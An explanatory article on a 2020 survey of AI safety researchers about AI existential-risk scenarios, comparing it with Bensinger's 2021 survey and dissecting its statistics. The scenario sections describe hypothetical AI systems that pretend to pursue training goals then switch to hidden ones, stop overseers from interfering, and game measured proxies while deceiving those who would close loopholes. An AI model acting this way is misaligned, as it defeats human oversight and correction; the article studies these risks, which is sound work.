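# The Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey of AI existential risk scenarios

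## Why the survey was run and which scenarios it described

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran an online survey of people who research the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that the catastrophe had happened through each of five scenarios, or in some other way. Seventy-five researchers answered. The project grew out of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers to the field do research in teams, and a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

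In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's short write-up, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), the median estimates for the five scenarios were nearly the same, and individual researchers disagreed a great deal about which scenario was most likely.

The survey was run when the best-known argument for worrying about AI had lost some of its authority. That argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) summarise it in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. AI capabilities jump suddenly, and a single system with general abilities and its own goals becomes able to dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal would then lead it to do terrible things, because almost any goal is easier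 to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off (Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence). Building such a system therefore ends in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

Critics challenged each premise. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values people intend), argued that slightly worse versions of a new technology usually come first, especially when many people are trying to build it. The research group AI Impacts studied the history of technology and found that sudden jumps are rare. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, with no general agent among them. Ben Garfinkel objected to predicting the goals AI will have from what is true of most possible goals. Most conceivable aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, but nobody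 expects to fly with the windows open, because designers select against it. Designers might select against power-seeking AI in the same way. Burden and colleagues think the case for concern still holds despite these objections. They argue that it never strictly depended on a sudden jump and that the other premises remain plausible, partly because general, goal-directed systems would probably make more money than the alternatives.

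By 2020 there were several newer accounts of how AI could go wrong, but most existed only as blog posts, which Clarke and colleagues found less detailed than a book and less rigorous than a peer-reviewed paper. It was no longer clear which ones specialists believed. The three gave two reasons for wanting to know. Working out a scenario properly takes a lot of time, so it helps to know first which ones leading researchers find plausible. Those researchers' opinions also shape what the wider community thinks, so the whole range of them should be visible. Replying to a reader in the LessWrong comments on the survey, one of the three described the question as what respondents think went wrong, if something does. They did not ask what anyone should do about the risks.

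### Definitions and two kinds of probability

The survey follows Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe as one in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out prematurely or permanently loses most of its potential for a good future. A catastrophe therefore need not kill anyone, and a worldwide tyranny with no prospect of ending could qualify.

An existential catastrophe *due to AI* is one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The survey's instructions listed three kinds of case that this includes:

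- AI directly causes the catastrophe.
- AI is a significant risk factor, so that no catastrophe would have occurred without it.
- Humanity survives, but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its full potential.

This is broad, and some readers of the results thought it much too broad.

The survey also collected probabilities of two sorts. An overall probability is a respondent's estimate that an existential catastrophe due to AI will happen at all. A conditional probability takes the catastrophe as given and asks how likely it is that a particular scenario was responsible. To get the absolute chance of a scenario, one multiplies the two:

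P(catastrophe through war) = P(catastrophe) × P(war, given a catastrophe)

Suppose two researchers both give war a conditional probability of 20%, but one puts the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5% and the other at 50%. Although they gave the same answer about war, the first thinks there is a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.20) that an AI-related war ruins humanity's future, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance (0.50 × 0.20).

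A scenario's conditional probability can also change for reasons unrelated to that scenario. To the extent that the scenarios exclude one another, their conditional probabilities must add up to 100%. If a new danger leads the first researcher to raise the overall probability from 5% to 10%, the conditional probability of war falls from 20% to 10%, although its absolute probability is still 1%.

### The five scenarios

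Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five most prominent scenarios from earlier discussions. In three, misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from what people want) gain control of the future. In the other two, people cause the damage deliberately, and AI enables or worsens it. The questionnaire described each scenario in a few lines and cited a longer text as the source.

In the **"Superintelligence"** scenario, a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Spending more on computing power might have the same result. Scott Alexander, whose blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) goes through the survey's scenarios one at a time, suggests that if $10,000 of computing power buys an AI with an IQ of 100, then $50,000 might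 buy one with an IQ of 500. Either way, one system becomes far more capable than any other before anyone has tested how it will use that advantage.

What a superintelligent system does depends on its goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, the system has the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Setting a limit of one million paperclips would not obviously help, because the system could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, and so would have a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting them. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so we can't rely on a very intelligent system to see that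 its goal is silly.

In the survey's version, a single AI system with goals "hostile to humanity" quickly becomes able to dominate the whole world, and little that people value is left afterward. "Hostile" is a slightly odd word for the paperclip machine, which has no ill will toward anyone. Clarke and colleagues wrote in a footnote that naming the scenario after Bostrom's book was probably a mistake, because the book contains many scenarios, although they thought this was the one most readers remember.

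Christiano opens his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) by saying that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. He then tells a story in two parts. The survey treated the parts as separate scenarios and described the second one first.

The scenario begins with AI training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well and discards the rest. Christiano compares this with competitive economies and natural ecosystems, and argues that it can likewise produce "greedy" patterns, which try to expand their own influence. A system that seeks influence can gain it by doing its assigned job well, because good results keep it in use and lead people to put it in charge of more important things. During training, it can therefore look just like a system that does the job for the intended reasons. Burden and colleagues add that the intended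 systems are a narrow target, because many more possible systems only pretend to care about the training objective.

While conditions stay normal, the influence-seekers behave well, and companies and governments hand them more and more work. Alexander imagines that an unusual event then limits people's attempts to control the AIs, and many of the AIs switch to their real goals at once. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". In the survey's description, the AIs fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans become extinct or otherwise permanently lose *all* influence over the future. Unlike the "Superintelligence" scenario, this one involves many systems and does not need a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

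In **Part 1 of "What failure looks like,"** the AIs do what their training rewards, but people find it easiest to reward what is easy to measure. Reported crimes are much easier to count than actual crimes, and reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than whether people live well. Machine learning is good at improving a measured number. For a while this also serves the real aim, but a sufficiently capable system will find ways to improve the number without serving the aim. Alexander's example is a robot policeman ordered to reduce the crime rate, which makes crimes as hard as possible to report and then deceives everybody who might close the loophole.

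People might notice some of this and still keep using the systems, because a firm or country that gave them up would fall behind its competitors. The systems gradually take over more of what society does, and their goals increasingly replace human goals in shaping the future. There is no single moment at which it becomes too late. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". In the survey's version, humans permanently lose *some* of their influence, whereas in part 2 they lose all of it. The survey's version also excludes any case in which the "Superintelligence" scenario or part 2 occurs.

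Clarke, one of the survey's authors, concentrated on part 1 in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), written largely during the same summer fellowship, because it seemed "more confusing and nebulous than part 2". Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, doubted that the outcome could stay so mild. He argued that if a system optimises an easy-to-measure goal hard enough, the universe ends up "tiled with molecular smiley faces", the same kind of outcome as in the paperclip factory example. Respondents who agreed with Hobson would have had trouble distinguishing part 1 from "Superintelligence".

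**War.** In this scenario, developments in AI worsen a war between humans, and the war causes an existential catastrophe that would not have occurred without those developments. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. The questionnaire referred respondents to a 2018 text by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance.

AI could bring this about in several ways. If it gives a great military advantage, the country that gets it first may use that advantage before others catch up, and its rivals may see this coming and strike first. Slides from a talk by Dafoe list ways AI could upset nuclear stability. Autonomous systems might escalate a conflict. Better intelligence, cyberattacks and drones might leave one side's nuclear forces open to a disarming strike, and deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its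 weapons would survive to hit back. States might also automate nuclear retaliation, a danger Dafoe connects with hypersonic weapons.

The last and broadest scenario is **misuse**, in which one or more actors cause an existential catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. It comes from a 2016 text by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Alexander's examples include terrorists who use AI to invent a superweapon or a bioweapon, a dictatorship that learns to predict and crush all dissent and so stays in power permanently, and billionaires who become a permanent feudal oligarchy. The dictatorship and the oligarchy need not kill large numbers of people, but they count as existential catastrophes under the second half of the definition, the permanent loss of a good future.

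The description of misuse excludes catastrophes from misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI. The war and misuse scenarios can still overlap. If a war would have broken out without AI, but AI weapons turned it into an existential catastrophe, a careful respondent could have put it under either heading. It fits the description of war, which requires only that the *catastrophe* depend on AI, and it isn't excluded from misuse, because the war itself did not depend on AI.

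The survey also included a catch-all option, "other scenarios", for anything else. For example, researchers had already discussed the possibility that AI would erode humanity's ability to deliberate competently, leaving it less able to deal with other existential risks. None of the five descriptions clearly covers this possibility.

### What the authors made public

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett posted their results on 8 June 2021 on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum, three linked discussion sites where much of this field's writing appears. The post is an abbreviated version that reports how respondents divided the risk between scenarios but leaves out their overall probabilities. Anyone who wanted the full results had to write to one of the authors and explain how they would use them.

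The post links to a copy of the questionnaire, which readers could fill in for their own interest, and to a document on the survey's limitations. Schuett says in a comment that the document discusses the overlap between scenarios. In a follow-up post of October 2021, *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke mentions that the document also covers the lack of preregistration, meaning that the team had not committed in advance to particular hypotheses or a way of testing them.

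Confidentiality may partly explain the reticence. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had promised participants that nobody else would see the raw answers, and Clarke recalls that it took a while to settle which summary statistics they could publish with everyone's agreement.

Some of what the post omits appeared elsewhere. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's institute) ran a separate survey on AI risk. He invited forecasts of its results in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* and published the results on 1 June 2021. In the discussion that followed, a member of the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett team gave the mean and median overall probabilities from their own survey, quoted its definitions, and wrote that the full results would be out that week. The team instead published the abbreviated post, in which they said only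 that they might publish the rest later.

The longer write-up circulated privately as a preprint titled *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*. Alexander, who summarised it in the summer of 2021, described it as "not currently public", and it appears never to have been published. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list of surveys by AI Impacts, still quoted only the forum post, and classed the survey as one about which scenarios are likely, with no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The only public evidence for the overall probabilities is therefore a forum comment and Alexander's summary.

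## Who answered and how likely they thought a catastrophe was

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people to take the survey and got 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. They wanted researchers who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* names twelve organisations whose staff received invitations. Five are academic centres: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. The others are AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Partnership on AI and the funder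 Open Philanthropy. The team also wrote to independent researchers these groups recommended.

OpenAI and DeepMind are not on the list, although both employed safety researchers in 2020. The sample therefore probably includes few safety researchers from companies that were building the most advanced systems. It is hard to be more exact about who answered because only 43 of the 75 respondents stated an affiliation. One of those 43 worked at MIRI.

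### Selection and non-response

People tend to go into AI safety because they already think AI could be dangerous, a point Alexander makes when he contrasts the survey with earlier ones sent to AI experts in general. A higher response rate would not have corrected for this, because all 135 people who received the survey had chosen to work on the risks of AI.

This selection may affect the median less than one would expect. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median probability they gave for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question, compared with a median of 10% in the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey. The comparison is loose because the surveys were three years apart and AI Impacts asked about a narrower set of outcomes.

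Non-response is a separate problem, because the 60 people who did not reply may have held different views from the 75 who did. The 56% response rate is good compared with other surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and AI Impacts' own 2023 survey got 15%. AI Impacts paid respondents and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation, to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Hiding the topic would have been harder in a survey of people who work on AI risk.

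Researchers can also follow up with people who did not answer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did this after surveying AI experts about when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. One conference speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", which suggested that sceptics might be staying away. As they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected the machines later, but Müller and Bostrom accepted that three answers were too few to settle the question. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's post reports no check of this kind.

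Of the 135 people invited, 75 answered, and the true median for the whole group could lie anywhere between the eighth lowest and the eighth highest of those 75 answers. If everyone had answered, the median would have been the 68th answer, counting from the lowest. If all 60 non-respondents had given higher numbers than anyone who replied, the 68th answer would be the eighth highest of the existing 75. If all 60 had given lower numbers, they would fill the first 60 places, and the median would be the eighth lowest of the existing answers.

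That is a wide range, and nobody has published the two answers at its ends. The respondents' mean was 23%. If every non-respondent had answered 0%, the mean for all 135 people would have been about 13%, and if they had all answered 100%, it would have been about 57%. Neither extreme is realistic. If the non-respondents were on average half as worried as the respondents, the mean for all 135 would be 18%.

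### The overall probabilities

Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI under three conditions. Here, "due to AI" means that humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by handling AI differently.

| Condition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| No further work on AI safety and governance by people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 32% | 25% |

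All six figures come from the team member's forum comment on Bensinger's results. Alexander repeated the three medians and added that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. He described the means as "a bit higher" than the medians, but the mean for a catastrophe at any time is more than double the median.

A gap that large means that some respondents gave much higher numbers than the rest. If the median is 10%, the lower half of the answers can't average more than 10%. For the whole group to average 23%, the upper half must average at least 35%. So a reader who hears only that "the typical researcher said 10%" misses a large group for whom catastrophe was a good deal more likely than that. (The answers also date from August 2020. In February 2026, a survey of AI safety leaders found a median of 25% for a differently worded question.)

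The figures for the next 50 years suggest that respondents saw this as a long-running danger. Means, unlike medians, can be subtracted from one another, so if the same people answered both questions, 12 of the 23 percentage points in the mean estimate fall in the first 50 years, up to about 2070, and the other 11 come later.

For the third condition, respondents had to imagine that people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or the rationality community put no more work or money into AI safety and governance, while nothing else important changed. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationality community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong forum. Alexander paraphrases the condition as a world where "we don't make a directed effort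 to prevent it", but that goes too far, because everyone outside these communities could keep working on the problem.

On average, respondents thought losing this work would raise the risk from 23% to 32%. Several of the invited organisations had close ties to these communities, so many respondents were not neutral. They were in effect estimating how much good they and their colleagues would do.

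### Bensinger's survey

Nine months later, Bensinger surveyed a similar group and got much higher estimates. His survey, described in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), ran from 3 to 26 May 2021 and went to about 117 people, of whom 44 (about 38%) replied. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics.

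There were only two questions. Both asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less" than it might have been, but they named different causes:

- The first question gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In a note, Bensinger explained that respondents should compare the real future with one in which civilisation made a huge effort, for instance with ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years.
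- The second gave the cause as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

The mean answer to the first question was about 30% and the median was 20%. For the second, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%.

The second result is hard to square with Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's. Bensinger's second question is about misaligned AI. It leaves out cases in which AI does just what a dictator or terrorist wants, and those cases count toward the total in the other survey. Someone with consistent views should therefore give the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett question a probability at least as high as Bensinger's. Yet its median was 10%, a third of his. At least half of their respondents answered 10% or less, while only 9 of the 43 people who gave Bensinger a single number for his second question did so. (One more gave a range, from 10% to 90%.)

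Bensinger's numbers seem the more unusual. A forum member who kept a database of published estimates ranked them about fourth highest out of roughly fifteen. The same person had guessed, in the comments on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, that the median for the first question would be 6%, but it was 20%.

Bensinger's lower response rate also leaves more room for error. More than half of the people he invited did not reply, so in principle their answers could have moved the median of the whole group to anywhere from 0% to 100%. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered.

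### Testing the explanations

Bensinger works at MIRI, where many researchers are very pessimistic, so his colleagues' answers may have raised the estimates. Of the 27 respondents to his survey who named an employer, five (19%) worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 (2%) in the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey. The mean answer among the five to the second question was 80%, and the median was 70%. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people Bensinger invited, so they were not much more likely to reply than anyone else.

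Bensinger published the anonymised answers, so it is possible to remove groups of respondents and recalculate the averages for his second question.

| Respondents | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave a single number | 43 | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone except the five from MIRI | 38 | 35% | 30% |
| Those who named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy only | 16 | 30% | 25% |
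| Governance and strategy researchers only | 10 | 32% | 16.5% |
| *Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents, any cause* | *75* | *23%* | *10%* |

MIRI staff account for part of the difference in means. Without them and the people who named no employer (some of whom may also work at MIRI), the mean drops to 27.8%, fairly close to the other survey's 23%. The median hardly changes and, at 26%, is still more than twice the other survey's median.

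Including OpenAI doesn't explain the gap either, because its six respondents gave a mean of about 21%, which lowered Bensinger's overall mean. Among Bensinger's respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which all received both surveys, the median is 25%. DeepMind's influence can't be checked because no respondent named it as an employer.

The kind of work respondents do seems to matter more for the median. Researchers who said they worked only on governance or strategy gave a median of 16.5%, while those who worked only on technical safety gave 35%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited several organisations that do mostly policy or general risk research, such as the centres at Georgetown and Cambridge, and Bensinger did not. A larger share of governance researchers could therefore have lowered the median in the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey. But the 16.5% figure comes from ten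 people, whose mean was still 32%, and the survey's published results don't include the numbers needed to test this explanation.

With so few respondents, some of the gap between the two surveys could be luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain it. Of the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI, six answered 10% or less. If half of all researchers in the field would give an answer that low, as the other survey's median suggests, a random group of 22 would include six or fewer of them only about 3 times in 100. However, neither group was a random sample, and the other survey's median is uncertain.

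Many respondents also told Bensinger that their numbers were uncertain or unstable. One respondent from CHAI or UC Berkeley, who had answered 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood "could easily move me tens of %age points".

The Clarke, Carlier and Schuett team member who published the overall probabilities thought question wording might have widened the gap. Some of the team's respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition, which would have lowered their estimates. Bensinger's phrase about the value of the future was meant to cover much the same outcomes, but it sounds like something more likely to happen.

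Comments from Bensinger's respondents show that they understood his second question in different ways. One person at FHI answered 50%, but noted that the question could be read as including futures that fall short because nobody ever built advanced AI. On the most plausible narrow reading, this person's answer was "more like 15%", and using that figure instead lowers the median for the 22 people from 26% to 18.5%. Another respondent had counted the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy, which few people would call a standard case of misalignment. If many others read the question this broadly, it was not really narrower than the one in the other survey.

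Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had people choose from a list of 33 probabilities, from 0.0001% to 100%, while Bensinger let people type in any probability. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many fine gradations at the low end make low answers seem normal and expected. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, but he doubted that the order made much difference.

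One person who apparently took the August 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% to questions where reputable colleagues would probably say 10%. This person answered honestly anyway, but others who felt the same unease may have lowered their estimates, and the many small numbers on the answer menu would have made that easier.

The options above 10% were only five points apart, so anyone who believed the risk was 30% could choose 30%. The small options are useful too, because a risk of 0.1% is very different in practice from one of 5%. If Alexander's range of 0.1% to 100% refers to this question, nobody chose any of the three lowest options.

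When people have no settled view, the way they are asked to give a probability can greatly change their answer. In a survey of college graduates, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages. Others from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before filling in the blank in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million. The effect is probably much smaller for specialists, who have usually thought about their numbers beforehand, but neither survey measured this.

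Bensinger suggested that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced some respondents. His survey came out of an argument on the EA Forum, where he had criticised an analysis for giving low probabilities to some AI risks. In that discussion he quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to the one in his first question, so anyone following the argument knew which answers would support him.

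Among respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) gave more than 10%, fewer than Bensinger had predicted. He accepted that this cast some doubt on his prediction. Respondents may still have adjusted their answers slightly to oblige, since nobody knows what they would have told a stranger.

The published answers show that MIRI staff's responses raised the mean in Bensinger's survey but don't explain its median, and that OpenAI staff's responses did not raise the mean. Researchers can't use these answers to separate the effects of wording, the menu and Bensinger's reputation, because the two surveys differed in all three respects. Opinions may also have changed in the nine months between the surveys. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to randomly split one group and give each half a different version of the survey. AI Impacts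 does this with question wording in its surveys of AI researchers.

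## How respondents divided the risk among the scenarios

Assuming a catastrophe due to AI had occurred, respondents on average gave the five named scenarios nearly equal probabilities. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reported only a range for these averages in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, but gave exact figures for "other scenarios". Three months later, Clarke and Martin published exact means for three of the five in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), taken from the unpublished full paper on the survey.

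| Scenario | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The mean for each of the five named scenarios is within two points of 16.7%, the share that someone with no opinion might give each of the six options. Few respondents divided the risk evenly, however. As with the overall probabilities, the means are higher than the medians, which suggests that some people gave much higher answers than the rest.

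### Why the medians do not add up

None of the three AI takeover scenarios ("Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like") had a median above 12.5%, so their medians add up to at most 37.5%. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reported a median of 50% for the three scenarios combined.

Both figures can be right. To get the 50%, one adds up each person's three answers first and then finds the middle total. Adding the three separate medians is a different calculation, and it can give a much lower number. Take three invented respondents who divide 100% among three scenarios:

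| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Second respondent | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Third respondent | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| *Median* | *20* | *10* | *20* | *50* |
| *Mean* | *33.3* | *30* | *36.7* | *100* |

Every respondent's answers total 100%, but the three medians add up to only 50%. Each respondent strongly favours one scenario, and the size of the one high answer for each scenario doesn't affect its median. It does affect the mean, so the three means still add up to 100%.

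The survey's medians for all six options also add up to less than 100%, somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. The rest of the probability comes from high answers, whose size doesn't affect the medians.

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin used the survey to estimate how much of the risk lies outside AI takeover. He wrote that war, misuse and "other scenarios" made up "around 40%" of the probability, "going by medians", apparently by adding the three medians (10%, 10% and 20%). But if each respondent's answers total 100%, whatever they did not assign to the takeover scenarios went to these three options. The median total for takeover was 50%, so the median total for the other three must also have been 50%. The means published by Clarke and Martin give almost the same answer, 51%. Martin's figure therefore understates the non-takeover risk that his report covers.

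Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took the 50% as a sign that worry about AI takeover was still common but was far from researchers' only concern. They contrasted this with discussion in the field, which was mostly about takeover. However, three of the six options were takeover scenarios, so a person who divided the probability evenly among the options would also have given takeover 50% in total.

### The missing points for war and misuse

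Means do add up, as long as the same people answer every question. The published means don't quite do so.

The three takeover means add up to 50%, but Clarke and Martin put the total at 49%. They explained that adding the distributions and then taking the mean gives a different result from adding the means directly. With a complete set of answers, the two methods always give the same result, so the one-point difference must come from rounding or gaps in the data.

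The original post and Clarke and Martin differ more on war and misuse. The post implies that each had a mean of at least 15%, or at least 30% together, while Clarke and Martin gave a combined 26%. Even with war and misuse at 15% each, the post's six means total 105%, and rounding could account for only about three of the five extra points.

A likely reason is that some respondents left scenarios blank. Clarke said in a comment on the EA Forum copy of the post that the team had asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. If some respondents followed this instruction, the mean for war covers only those who answered that question.

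Suppose one researcher gives war 30% and everything else 70%, while another leaves war blank and gives everything else 100%. The mean for war is 30%, because only one researcher answered. The mean for everything else is 85%, so the two means add up to 115%. If the blank counts as zero, the mean for war falls to 15% and the total falls to 100%.

The original post may have left the blanks out, while Clarke and Martin counted them as zeros. Their three figures (49% for takeover, 26% for war and misuse, and 25% for the rest) add up to 100%. Relatively few blanks could produce the gap. If 10 of the 75 respondents had skipped war and 10 had skipped misuse, counting the blanks as zeros would lower a combined 30% to 26%.

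The medians also suggest that some respondents left scenario questions blank. The survey's menu of probabilities included 10% and 15% but nothing in between. If the scenario questions used this menu, a median of 12.5% must be the midpoint between answers of 10% and 15%. A median can fall between two answers only when the number of answers is even, but 75 people took the survey. So at least one person gave no answer for each scenario with a median of 12.5%.

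All this is inference, and neither post explains the gap. Clarke and Martin might have subtracted the other two figures from 100%. Some respondents' answers might also have totalled more than 100%, since the scenarios overlap.

If many respondents left blanks for scenarios they had barely considered, the means would tend to be higher, because people who have spent longer thinking about a scenario probably take it more seriously. This could matter more for war and misuse than for "Superintelligence", which had received far more attention.

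### How much respondents disagreed

Nearly equal averages could result from everyone thinking the scenarios are about equally likely, or from six equal-sized groups each being convinced of a different scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published several statistics that help show where the respondents fell between these extremes.

The most useful measure of spread is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the answers from their mean. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 across the six options. These deviations are large, given that most of the means are only 15% to 18%.

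For comparison, the three worked out what the number would be if respondents were split evenly into six completely polarised camps, each giving 100% to one option and 0% to the others. For any one scenario, a sixth of the respondents would answer 100% and five-sixths would answer 0%, so the mean would be one-sixth, or 16.7%. The believers would be five-sixths away from that mean and everyone else would be one-sixth away. The average distance is therefore:

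(1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28

That is about 28 percentage points. The figure for "Superintelligence", 13 points, is a little under half of that, so respondents were about midway between perfect agreement and total polarisation.

The benchmark of 28 points fits the five named scenarios, whose means are all close to 16.7%, but it is too low for "other scenarios", whose mean is 25%. The largest possible mean absolute deviation for a mean of *m* is 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*), which is 37.5 points when the mean is 25%. If the deviation of 18 points belongs to "other scenarios", as seems likely, it is also a little under half of the maximum.

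The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. Of the six ranges, the narrowest was 15 points, for "Superintelligence", and the widest was 31 points. Even for "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more.

The interquartile range would miss the disagreement between the six polarised camps. Five-sixths of the answers for each scenario would be 0%, including those at both quartiles, so the range would be zero. But because the interquartile range leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, the ranges in the survey show that the differences did not come only from a few people with extreme views.

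For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a conditional probability of 70% or more. This is weak evidence about the group as a whole, because six people out of 75 would be enough to produce it.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also counted how many respondents thought some of the scenarios unlikely:

| Gave a low probability to | 10% or less | 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scenario | 96% | 77% |
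| At least two scenarios | 89% | 51% |
| At least three scenarios | 64% | not published |

An even split would put every scenario at 16.7%, so these figures show that most respondents did not divide the probability equally. But someone could answer 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30, and so count in all three rows of the 10% column, without holding a particularly strong opinion. The 5% column is better evidence of strong opinions, since half of the respondents gave at least two scenarios 5% or less.

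These counts are evidence of disagreement only when combined with the means. If everyone had dismissed the same two scenarios, the percentages could be just as high, but those two scenarios would have had very low means. None did, so different people must have dismissed different scenarios. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, likewise said that the scenarios came out about equally likely overall, even though individual researchers were "opinionated".

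### How sure they were

Respondents were not very confident in their answers. They rated their certainty from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked their answers at random and 6 meant they were as certain as one can be about the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2.

The spread is harder to interpret when respondents are unsure of their answers. Two people who confidently give "Superintelligence" 5% and 20% probably have different beliefs about how AI will develop, but if both are close to guessing, either might have given the other's answer on a different day. Some of the 13-point average deviation is probably this kind of noise. Researchers would have to survey the same people again to find out how much.

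### Looking for camps

Disagreement can also follow a pattern. Half the field may worry about AI taking over and the other half about what people will do with it. If so, respondents who gave a high probability to war would tend to give a high probability to misuse too, and low probabilities to the takeover scenarios.

Bensinger asked on the EA Forum whether there were any strong correlations between scenarios. Clarke posted the coefficient for each pair and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". He added that the correlations might have been stronger without the one-hour instruction.

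Weak correlations are evidence against two or three big blocs of researchers, but they can't rule out six small ones. In the polarised example, the correlation between any two options would be only −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The six answers always total 100%, so a higher answer for one option means a lower total for the others, but that reduction is spread over five options. Weak correlations are therefore what we would expect if each researcher had a favourite scenario and no particular view about the rest.

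Alexander, who had seen the full paper, reported in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that respondents in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical respondents were more worried about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. He found the graphs hard to read but estimated the difference as around 10% versus 15%.

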